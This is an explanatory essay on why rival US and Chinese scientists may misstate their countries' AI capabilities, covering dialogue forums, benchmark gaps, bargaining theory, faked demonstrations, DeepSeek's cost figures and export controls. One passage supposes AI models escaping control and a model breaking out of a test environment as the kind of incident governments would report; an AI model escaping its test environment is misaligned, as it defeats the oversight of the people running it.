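# Why rival states' scientists may misstate their own countries' AI capabilities, and how joint fact-finding can guard against it

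## What a claim about national AI capability is, and how it can mislead

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence systems, and neither can see everything the other has. Companies in both countries publish some models, test scores and prices, but they withhold much more, including unreleased models, the chips behind them and their military work. Game theorists call this private information, meaning what one side knows about itself and the other cannot observe. So when scientists from the two countries discuss how strong their AI is, the listener usually has to take the other's claims on trust or discount them.

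A capability claim is a statement about what a country's AI systems can do, or about the chips, money and people behind them. "Our best model is three months behind yours" is a capability claim, and so is "we have nothing that could do that". A misstatement is any claim that leaves the listener with a false picture, whether the speaker is lying or honestly citing an outdated number. A method that only detects lies would miss honest mistakes. Joint fact-finding, an inquiry in which the parties to a dispute agree on the questions, methods and experts and examine the evidence together, is meant to catch both.

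### The forums and the people in them

As of early December 2026, the official US–China talks on AI consist of one dialogue, with a single reported session, and one warning channel, with no published rules. The two governments had met on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, but held no second round. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start again (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said the first session took place in September, during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

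Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Each government published its own short statement, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, which differ slightly. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's name for AI, with the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese State Council wrote of an AI dialogue and put the next exchange "in" November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, which is consistent with the two governments having issued parallel announcements rather than a signed text.

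Accounts of what the dialogue will discuss differ. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary listed neither item, and that nobody had announced who would staff the incident channel or how serious an event must be to trigger it. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected three topics: a shared grading of risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger say for China and other countries. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* also cited a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very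 short in September and that the specifics would wait for November.

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session of the US-China AI dialogue as set for that month, but there seems to be no later public report of a session.

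Unofficial talks have a longer history than official ones and are more active. Diplomats call them Track II dialogues. They bring together experts from rival states and are usually run by think tanks or universities. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) names two American hosts, the National Committee on US–China Relations and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026) draws on seven years of one dialogue about AI and national security. Governments sometimes use these meetings to test ideas they are not ready to propose formally. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told NPR that years of quiet Track II work made possible the 2024 US–China agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who joined several such discussions in Shanghai and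 Beijing in the summer of 2026, said that people speak more candidly there because nobody has to reach a public consensus.

Comparisons of national AI strength are hard to keep out of these forums, though none of them exists for that purpose. To agree on what counts as a serious loss of control, experts need some idea of what current models do when they escape control. An incident alert is also a capability claim, because a government that warns its rival that a model broke out of a test environment reveals that it has a model able to do so.

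Governments have practical reasons to want to know how advanced a rival's AI is. Former US officials told Chow that Washington values safety talks partly for what it can learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Such information matters for deterrence, because a government that thinks its rival has a formidable tool for cyberattacks may act more cautiously. It also matters for export controls, which are government limits on selling or sharing technology abroad, here mainly advanced chips and AI know-how. The case for tightening or dropping them rests on beliefs about how far the other side has got without the restricted technology. Safety agreements depend on the same beliefs. When US companies pushed in September 2026 for a global slowdown in cutting-edge development, the idea was not well received in China, NPR reported. A slowdown tends to keep countries in their current positions,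 so whether it looks fair depends a great deal on how far apart one thinks they are.

### What "capability" covers

Most public comparisons concern released models, especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A frontier model need not be public, however. Testers give the models a fixed set of problems, called a benchmark, and compare scores. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports one such comparison, in which analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between US and Chinese models at about 3 percent after the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. The article does not explain what the 3 percent is a percentage of.

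The same article quotes Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, as putting the gap at two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Seven weeks later, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* on the technology site Tom's Hardware, Ahmed (2026) wrote that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months", pointing to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another model's outputs. The two claims do not strictly contradict each other, because Ahmed gave an upper bound on what may happen and Zhang gave an opinion about the present. Still, a reader who sees "3 percent", "two months" and "nine months" in the same autumn might understandably suspect that someone is lying.

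Nobody need be. A gap in scores turns into a gap in time only through the speed at which the leader improves:

lag in months ≈ difference in score ÷ the leader's gain in score per month

Suppose the difference in scores is 3 points. If the leading models gain one point a month, the follower is three months behind, but if they gain a third of a point a month, it is nine months behind. Scores also bunch up near the top of a test. A model that solves 95 problems in 100 leads one that solves 92 by only 3 points, but the weaker model fails 60 percent more often (8 times rather than 5). That hardly matters to someone who wants help with homework, but it matters a lot to someone who wants a long chain of steps to run without a mistake.

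The date of a comparison can matter as much as the scale. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that it stood ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models. A Chinese scientist could have truthfully said "third" in July, but a listener who relied on that ranking in an October meeting would have been badly out of date.

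*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a set of charts from SPAR, a research programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, shows how much a measured lead can depend on the metric. It used three metrics and found an American lead of anywhere from 1.4 to 6.8 percent. The highest figure is nearly five times the lowest, although they cover the same period and much the same models.

All of these figures describe models that companies have chosen to release. A laboratory may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The public gap is smaller than the real one if American laboratories hold back their best models longer than Chinese laboratories do, and larger if Chinese laboratories hold theirs back longer, but benchmark tables can't show which is the case.

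The answer is different again for compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne. This is consistent with the 3 percent figure, because a country can get close on released models by using bought, rented or older chips more cleverly, even while its own chip industry lags far behind. People disagree about whether the gap in models or the gap in chips better predicts the next few years, and a speaker can hide that disagreement by saying only that China is "close" or "far behind".

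The ranking changes again when cost is considered. SPAR found that only American models compete at the very top, while just below it Chinese models often give more performance for the money. Claims about cost can also mislead, because they may refer to the price of using a model, the cost of its final training run (the figure that made DeepSeek famous) or the cost of the whole programme behind it. On economic use, China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in 30 days on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. That made it the most-used model there. The figure reflects price and popularity among OpenRouter's customers, who are not a representative group, and is weak evidence of which country's models can do the hardest tasks. There is no public ranking for military use, though it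 is probably what the delegates' governments would most like to know about.

### Ways to leave a false picture

An invented case helps distinguish the kinds of misstatement. A laboratory has released a model that solves 60 of the 100 problems on a difficult programming test, and it has an unreleased model that solves 75. The laboratory owns 20,000 advanced chips and rents another 20,000 abroad. One of its scientists is meeting a delegation that knows only about the released model.

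If the scientist knows about the unreleased model and says "our best model solves 60", they are lying, because they know the statement is false. Saying "our best model solves 90" would also be a lie. A lie can understate or overstate capability, and in this case outsiders can't test it because they can't run the unreleased model.

The scientist could also mislead by omission, talking for twenty minutes about the released model and never mentioning the other. Every sentence would be true, but the delegation would assume the account was complete because it sounded thorough.

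"We own 20,000 chips" is a true but partial figure if the laboratory also uses chips it doesn't own. Giving a partial figure resembles omission, but it also discourages further questions, because people who hear a total tend to stop asking. A delegation that relies on this one estimates the laboratory's compute at half of what it is. A careful listener would have asked how many chips the laboratory uses, but that question is easy to think of only once one knows how the figure can mislead.

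A chosen yardstick is a measure the speaker picks because it gives the answer they want. Our scientist might skip the programming test and cite a language test on which the laboratory leads the world. The choice is often innocent. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models are broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities and can have an edge in Chinese-language tasks. That may well be right, and it would mislead only a listener who assumed the same about other tasks, such as finding flaws in software.

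Silence can also mislead, even though it makes no claim, because listeners draw conclusions from it. If the scientist answers nine questions freely and declines the tenth, the delegation will guess that the tenth touched on something sensitive, and may be wrong. When a government deliberately uses silence to leave a rival unsure whether it has a capability, this is called strategic ambiguity. Silence misleads much less when it follows a known rule. If a scientist is known never to discuss unreleased models, whatever they can do, the delegation has no reason to read anything into a refusal.

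Last, the scientist may say "our best model solves 60" and believe it, because a team in another building has a better model and has told nobody. Or the released model's 60 may be too high because some of the test's problems were in its training data and it had partly memorized the answers. These honest errors leave the delegation as misinformed as the lie would. Motivated reasoning, the psychologists' term for weighing evidence so that it supports what one wishes to believe, falls between honest error and lying.

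Under this definition, a lie that the delegation does not believe is not a misstatement, because it creates no false picture. If the scientist tells the truth and the delegation wrongly discounts it, the delegation is misinformed, but there has been no misstatement. Remedies therefore need to make false claims harder to get away with and true ones easier to believe. Checking a transcript sentence by sentence would catch the lie and perhaps the error, but it would miss the omission, the partial figure and the convenient yardstick, since each of them consists of true sentences.

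### Whose claim, and about whose country

Scientists who describe their own country's AI capabilities may know the truth, and their foreign listeners cannot check what they say. When they describe the rival's capabilities instead, the listeners know more than they do. If an American tells Chinese colleagues how good Chinese models are, the colleagues mainly learn what Americans believe, or how much American intelligence has found out. A careful speaker may therefore guard their views about the rival as closely as facts about their own country.

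Most claims about the rival, however, have a domestic audience. Bessent made the remark about Chinese chips while defending new US limits on China's access to advanced ones. He also mentioned that Chinese firms had ordered few of the H200, the best Nvidia chip they may buy under licence. Few orders could mean that China is struggling, but they could also mean that its own chips had become good enough or that its government was telling firms to buy at home. The American accusation of "industrial-scale" distillation, which ABC News reports, is also a claim about the rival, but it concerns what the Chinese scores show rather than whether they are accurate. A laboratory that reached a score by copying might not be able to reach the next one alone.

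Statements about "the gap" mix the two kinds of claim, because a gap is one country's level minus the other's. Anyone who states it combines some inside knowledge of their own country with a guess about the other, and readers can't tell from the stated gap which part an error came from.

Reports from Track II meetings are another step removed from the evidence. Shanahan told NPR that Chinese participants had begun saying, roughly, that they know they are not at parity in some areas but that AI is too important not to discuss. This is an American's paraphrase of what unnamed Chinese colleagues conceded about their own country. It is good evidence that some of them talk this way in private, but weak evidence of where Chinese AI stands. It does not identify the areas, and participants in such meetings are often retired officials and think-tank scholars who may never have seen an unreleased model.

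A scientist who describes their country's AI capabilities may represent at least three sets of interests: their own, their employer's and their state's. The scientist may want a good reputation among foreign colleagues, an invitation to the next conference, or fewer accidents. The employer wants customers and investors, and may want to keep its plans from a rival company. The state wants leverage. These interests sometimes align, but they can also conflict. For example, a company about to sell shares would like the world to hear that its model is the best in the country, while its government would prefer foreigners to think the country is struggling. What the scientist says depends on which interest is strongest at the time, and even the scientist may not be entirely sure which one that is.

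The law also puts pressure on scientists. In the United States, the Espionage Act makes it a crime to pass national defence information to people not entitled to it, and staff with security clearances must report foreign travel and many foreign contacts. The Export Administration Regulations, which also apply to people without clearances, treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even in conversation. They exempt published information and fundamental research. Most company scientists have also signed confidentiality agreements.

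China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, allows information about science and technology to be classified as state secrets. People whose jobs give them access to such secrets need official approval to go abroad, and they remain under restrictions for a time after they leave those jobs. The revised law also covers "work secrets", information inside government bodies that is not a state secret but could do harm if disclosed. Informal limits may matter as much. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information about China's progress. The United States also restricts travel, through a 2020 presidential proclamation barring entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to China's military-industrial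 effort.

In both countries, then, scientists are safest talking about what has already been published. Even an honest delegate will say a lot about released models and little about anything else. Nobody is sure exactly where the legal line is, so prudent people stay well short of it. This caution, rather than any intent to deceive, probably explains much of what goes unsaid in these talks.

### How far published scores run high

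SPAR compared one narrow class of capability claims, the benchmark scores that AI companies report for their own models, with outside testers' results. It found 194 pairs of scores for the same model on the same benchmark. The companies' scores were higher by 5.0 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.51 to 6.55, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

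SPAR then compared American with Chinese companies and found no significant difference (p = 0.29). If companies in both countries overstated by the same amount, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 29 times in 100. This is decent evidence against the idea that Chinese laboratories inflate their scores far more than American ones. SPAR concludes that no region is uniquely untrustworthy, but the test cannot quite establish that, because a sample of 194 could fail to reveal a real difference of a point or two.

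The 5 points don't measure dishonesty either. A company can get a higher score than an outside tester by giving its model more attempts, better instructions, more computing time or the use of tools, and it may disclose all of this in a footnote. Most of the excess could come from the chosen yardstick, with some from honest error and perhaps a few lies, and the average does not separate them.

For anyone comparing countries, the size of the excess matters more than its cause, because 5 points is about as large as the American lead that SPAR was trying to measure. If both sides report their own scores and both run 5 points high, the gap between them stays the same. But comparing a Chinese company's own score with an outside tester's score for an American model can erase much or all of the lead, even if neither model has changed. Comparing an American company's own score with an outside tester's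 score for a Chinese model would roughly double it.

These numbers warrant caution. SPAR's page names no authors or underlying paper, so other researchers cannot readily check how the pairs were chosen and matched. The data stop at 20 March 2026, before Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the American models released in response to them. The data are also sparse, since the 194 pairs cover only about one in 670 of the roughly 130,000 possible combinations of the 447 models and 291 benchmarks SPAR tracked. Many of those combinations would make no sense to test, but outside testers presumably favor well-known models and popular benchmarks, and companies know this.

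That last point limits how far the finding applies to a closed meeting. A company that publishes a benchmark score expects strangers to rerun the test within days, and the score still comes out 5 points high. A scientist describing an unreleased model or a military programme doesn't expect that kind of check. SPAR's data contain no claims of that sort, so they can't show whether such claims are less accurate, as one might guess. The data also come from companies seeking customers, which have strong reasons to look capable and hardly any to look weak, while a delegate facing a rival government can have reasons for both.

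## Reasons to overstate: deterrence, bargaining and money

Companies want to look capable in order to win customers. A scientist who speaks for a country may have a further reason to exaggerate: a rival may think twice before challenging a country it believes to be strong. The argument has four premises:

1. A rival decides how to treat a country partly by how strong it believes the country to be.
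2. A country that its rival believes to be strong gets better terms.
3. The rival cannot see the country's strength directly.
4. What the country's scientists say changes the rival's beliefs.

If all four are true, a country gains when its scientists overstate its AI capabilities. Each is partly true but open to a serious objection.

Before challenging a rival, leaders weigh its strength, but also what they could win and what they could lose by waiting. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), describes how a Japanese council decided to attack Russia in February 1904 even though the chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, and only if the attack began immediately.

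Looking strong can also bring worse terms, because a frightened rival may arm instead of conceding. After the United States deployed its F-117 stealth aircraft in the 1980s, the Soviet military raised its air defence budget by 8 percent a year, according to Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* reports that most of the scientists who pushed for an American atomic bomb did so because they feared a German one, but that Hitler had decided in June 1942 against a crash programme. Noema's *The U.S. is overly paranoid about China’s tech rise* attributes some of the fear in Washington that fed the trade war to Chinese triumphalism.

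Rival states may already know roughly how strong a country's AI is, because anyone can test a released model and governments spy. From 1977 to 1985 a Soviet radar engineer, Adolf Tolkachev, passed secrets to the United States, and Mahnken thinks his information was particularly important to what Washington knew about Soviet stealth research. The Soviets learned of the American stealth work from the magazine *Aviation Week* within a year of the first studies. A scientist who exaggerates to a well-informed delegation deters nobody and is harder to believe at the next meeting.

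The premise about scientists' words looks the weakest of the four. A rival that knows why a country might exaggerate will discount what it hears, including the truth, although boasts sometimes work, as Khrushchev's about missiles did for a time. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Russia meant the warning, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had predicted three days earlier that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

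### Why rivals do not simply tell each other the truth

Fearon uses that episode to illustrate a general theory, which starts from a puzzle. War destroys things both sides value, so some settlement should nearly always be better for both than fighting. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth an average of $30 to each (half of 100, minus 20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

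In the same example, a state gains from a reputation for strength whether or not it really is stronger. Suppose it persuades the other state that it would win 70 percent of the time. The other state now values fighting at only $10 (30 percent of 100, minus 20) and will accept anything above that. The first state can therefore hold out for almost $90, instead of about $70 at most.

If both states feel certain of victory, however, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much. Fearon argues that fully rational states could disagree like this only if they had private information, since perfect reasoners with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. They could then avoid the war by pooling what they know. But each also wants a good deal, so it has reason to exaggerate its strength if that might win concessions, and to hide its strength if disclosure would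 help an enemy prepare. Neither can therefore accept the other's account without checking it.

This hurts honest states too. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and refused to make real compromises. Japanese leaders knew far better how much their army had improved, but as Fearon points out, they could not simply announce it, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them.

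Private information and reasons to bluff are present in most disputes, but most disputes do not end in war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, therefore argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to AI but puts more weight on his other mechanism, the difficulty of making promises that a rival can rely on. Even perfectly honest capability claims would not remove that difficulty. Still, the incentive to exaggerate is much the same when the alternative to a deal is an unrestrained race or tighter export controls rather than war.

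### A bluffing game

A small game shows why words lose their force. A country is either strong or weak in AI, and only the country knows which. Its rival must decide whether to press it for concessions. The rival gains 5 by pressing a weak country, loses 10 by pressing a strong one, and gets nothing by holding back. If p is the rival's estimate of the chance that the country is strong, pressing brings it on average

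5 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 5 − 15p

The rival's expected gain from pressing is positive when p is below one third. If the rival puts p at one quarter, its expected gain is 1.25, so it will press.

Now suppose the country can say whether it is strong or weak before the rival decides whether to press it. If countries told the truth, the rival would believe them and press only the weak ones. But a weak country could then escape pressure by saying "strong", with no penalty for lying. So weak and strong countries both say "strong", the rival learns nothing, and its estimate stays at one quarter. It presses exactly as it would have if the country had said nothing. Fearon proves a similar result for his own model, in which one state makes the same demand whatever the other announces.

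Countries can keep claiming to have strong AI capabilities long after everyone has stopped believing them, because when every country makes that claim, a rival may take anything less as an admission of weakness.

Suppose next that the country can demonstrate its AI's abilities, for instance by having it solve difficult problems that the rival has chosen. A strong country loses 1 by doing this, in effort and revealed secrets, while a weak country loses 6 because it would have to acquire the ability it lacks. Either gains 4 if it deters the rival.

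| | Value of deterring the rival | Cost of the demonstration | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong country | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Weak country | 4 | 6 | −2 |

A strong country gives the demonstration and a weak one does not, so the rival can tell them apart. The demonstration is a costly signal, an act that a weak party would lose by imitating. It works because the gain of 4 is more than the strong country's cost of 1 but less than the weak country's cost of 6. The difference in cost is essential. If the demonstration cost each country 3, a weak country would also gain by giving it.

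Fearon writes that states back up their words by building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, or staking their leaders' reputations at home. He adds that such signals can raise the risk of war, because one way for a state to show strength and resolve is to run a real risk that a weak or irresolute state would be least willing to run. Similarly, a live cyberattack using AI would convincingly demonstrate a state's skill but would also endanger peace.

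### How cheaply AI strength can be faked

The demonstration in the game worked because faking it was not worthwhile. Missy Cummings, then an engineering professor at Duke University, doubted that this holds for AI. In her essay for Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable* (2020), she argued that a country can fairly easily act as if it had advanced AI, and that the appearance may matter as much as the ability. During the Cold War, anyone could count the ships a navy sent into foreign ports, but nobody can inspect software that way, and the audience at a demonstration may not know whether people are secretly doing the work. Her examples came from American business, where people had posed as calendar-scheduling chatbots, and call centre employees had done transcription that was supposed to be automatic.

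In the game, this reduces what a weak country loses by faking a demonstration from 6 to 3. Deterring the rival is still worth 4, so faking is now worthwhile, and demonstrations no longer cleanly separate strong countries from weak ones. In one stable outcome, strong countries always demonstrate, weak ones fake it two-thirds of the time, and the rival leaves demonstrators alone three-quarters of the time. A demonstration then raises the rival's estimate of the probability that the country is strong only from one quarter to one third, at which point the rival is indifferent between pressing and holding back.

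Cummings also worried that rivals who believe the fake might spend heavily to match a capability that nobody has and perhaps nobody can build. She compared this to driverless cars, on which companies had spent more than $100 billion, spurred by inflated promises. That comparison is much weaker now that Waymo runs taxis without drivers in several American cities. A country that fakes an AI capability to make its rival waste money may instead prompt the rival to develop that capability. Faking has also become harder for released models, which outsiders can run, though not for unreleased or military ones.

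A demonstration can mislead without being a fraud. In December 2023 Google introduced Gemini with a video in which the model seemed to discuss drawings and objects with a person in real time. Google acknowledged that its staff had used still images and typed prompts. Later, Google described how AI agents had built an operating system. The newsletter Normal Tech objected that the write-up did not make clear how many attempts this took or whether people had stepped in, and that Google had not reported any check for copied code. The achievement may have been real, but readers could not tell how much of it to credit to the agents.

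In the early 1980s the US Army planned to fake a hit, if necessary, in its Homing Overlay Experiment, which tested whether an interceptor could hit a missile warhead in flight. Mahnken writes that the test directors meant to blow up the target if the interceptor came close enough, which would have looked like a hit. The interceptors missed by so much that the directors never did it. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), an investigation by Congress's auditors, found that the plan covered the first two of four tests and that the Army wanted to deceive the Soviet Union and influence arms control talks.

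The fourth test, in June 1984, was reported as a hit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, former officials told the New York Times in 1993 that this test was also rigged and that the programme had misled both Congress and Moscow. GAO found no evidence that the Defense Department had deceived Congress about the test's success, but Mahnken reports that the team had illuminated the target to make it easier for the interceptor's sensors to find.

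Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously, but they were reacting to President Reagan's whole programme and to America's technical reputation, so it is hard to attribute any of their response to the deception. The Pentagon abandoned the deception partly because exposure would have damaged that reputation.

Mahnken, a former Pentagon official, suggests that the United States might hint at capabilities that don't exist, including in poorly understood areas of science, to strengthen deterrence and make rivals spend money. He also advises scepticism about Chinese and Russian capabilities that look too good to be true. Chinese scientists can read his proposal too, and it gives them a reason to discount what American colleagues tell them.

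### Investors, budgets and customers

Much exaggeration is motivated by money or prestige rather than deterrence. Start-ups need money from investors who often cannot judge the technology. Publicly funded laboratories need officials to believe that the last grant was well spent. Companies want foreign businesses to build on their models instead of another country's, and scientists want prestige. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, traces some AI hype to the research community and warns that overestimating a technology can narrow research and expose the public to harm.

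A foreign government may read such claims as statements about national strength, even when the speaker meant them for a different audience. In August 1980, ten weeks before a presidential election, US Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the country was developing stealth technology that significantly altered the military balance. The claim was true, but according to Mahnken, Brown made it partly to deflect criticism of the Carter administration for cancelling the B-1 bomber. In the dispute over the 1984 missile test, some in Congress feared that a misleading account of the test had helped to justify a $30 billion investment in missile defence.

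How much to trust a claim depends partly on its audience. A company that lies to investors in an American securities filing risks fines and lawsuits, so the filing is somewhat better evidence than a conference talk.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, it reported a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. heise online's *DeepSeek* describes a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would take about eight weeks to complete those hours. DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only V3's official training, not earlier research and experiments. Sceptics cited in *How DeepSeek Did It* pointed out that it also excluded salaries, data and failed runs. Because the rent was hypothetical, the figure did not show what DeepSeek had paid for its chips.

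People soon repeated the figure without these caveats. The programmer Willison concluded that one could now train a "frontier-class" model, at least by 2024 standards, for less than $6 million. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* at first called the cited numbers "not yet true", then added a note that this referred mostly to how the public read them, since DeepSeek had stated the limits explicitly. Investors panicked at the idea that a Chinese company had built a competitive model for about 5 percent of the American cost.

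That percentage relied on American figures that were vaguer than DeepSeek's. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had given $100 million as the current cost of training a model. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* observed that neither explained what he was counting. Either figure might have covered only the final training run or also the work that led up to it.

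Chip-hours are a fairer comparison. Willison notes that Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours for its Llama 3.1 405B model, eleven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. At $2 an hour, Meta's would cost about $62 million. So DeepSeek's efficiency was impressive, even if the popular story was wrong.

Some of the corrections also compared different kinds of cost. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy, plus $944 million to operate. High-Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek, also used those servers for its own work, including trading. The $1.6 billion and $5.6 million figures don't contradict each other, because the first is an outside estimate of what a whole fleet cost to buy and the second is a notional rent for one job.

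The headline version of DeepSeek's report was a misstatement, although the full report was not. The headline version overstated what a small budget could achieve and understated DeepSeek's resources, which matters to anyone judging whether export controls are working. DeepSeek later published an even lower figure, $294,000 for its R1 model. That figure also left out the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time, in a supplementary document, that it owned some of Nvidia's A100 chips.

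### Hu Angang and the claim that China had overtaken America

Hu Angang, an economist at Tsinghua University, told a seminar in April 2017 that China had overtaken the United States in all respects. According to Asia Times, he dated this to 2013 for economic power, 2015 for technology and 2012 for overall strength. He said that by 2016 China stood at 1.15, 1.31 and 1.36 times the American level on these three measures. The overall date is oddly earlier than the other two, so other parts of his index must have raised the total. According to Russia in Global Affairs, he had written in an earlier article that China overtook America overall in 2013.

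Much of Hu's result came from his choice to measure the economy at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China. On that basis, his Institute for Contemporary China Studies put China's output in 2017 at 1.19 times America's, but at market exchange rates it was less than two thirds of America's. Purchasing power parity is a sensible way to compare living standards, but it is a poor guide to what a country can buy abroad, such as advanced chips. Another Chinese study, translated by the monitoring group MEMRI, compared 40 indicators and found America well ahead.

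In the summer of 2018, 27 Tsinghua graduates petitioned for Hu's dismissal, and more than 500 alumni reportedly agreed to sign. Washington was raising tariffs at the time and had recently brought the Chinese telecoms company ZTE close to ruin. *China's social media users call for sacking of 'triumphalist' academic* described the petition as part of a wider reaction against propaganda that exaggerated China's strength. The signatories complained that Hu was frightening other countries and misleading China's own leaders. The deterrence argument leaves out the second danger, that a government can come to believe boasts meant for other countries.

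Hu's claim that China had surpassed America alarmed people in Washington, but Jane Hayward, who had worked for him as a researcher, suspected that he made it to weaken Chinese hawks, who justified their policies by pointing to a powerful American threat. Her article *Is Hu Angang Really an Ultra-nationalist?* (Made in China Journal, 2018) cites his past calls for cooperation with the United States and his warnings about American overspending on defence, which appeared in a 2017 article making the same claim. Many observers assumed instead that he was flattering the leadership, and Hayward agreed that he had reason to seek the leaders' attention. Chinese think tanks prize the short handwritten comments that senior officials add to policy reports, and count them when they evaluate staff, and Hu collected an unusual number. Hayward presented her explanation as her own interpretation, and because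 she knew Hu well, she may have been inclined to read him kindly.

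## Reasons to understate or to stay ambiguous

Hu's critics complained that his boasts frightened other countries. A scientist who shares that worry may prefer to sound weak, and export controls are the most concrete reason to do so. A Chinese AI researcher might think that Washington tightens its controls when it believes China is getting strong, and that it bases this belief partly on what Chinese scientists say. Looser controls would let the researcher's laboratory buy or rent better chips. If the researcher also thinks nobody can check such statements before Washington decides, they have a reason to play down China's capabilities.

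How good this reasoning is depends on what the controls restrict and what triggers them.

### Export rules in late 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips could still rent them in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, announced a rule against this on 15 November (BIS, 2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

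Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than a certain amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, unless the buyer is American-owned. The rule also repeals most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

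Washington's next decisions on chip exports and cloud access could greatly affect how much computing power Chinese firms can use. *Recursive Self-Denial* (Rhodium Group, 2026) estimates that if Washington enforced its controls strictly and withdrew the licences for H200 chips, the United States would have 12 times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese firms could use, instead of 6 times. If it let Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, the ratio would peak at 7 in 2027 and fall to 5 or 3 by 2030, depending on how well China's own chip production goes.

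China is tightening its rules as well. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export they would ban or restrict. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies among the 40 additions. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers installing restricted models abroad, but not using them through apps, websites or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The consultation was due to close on 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers until the rules are final.

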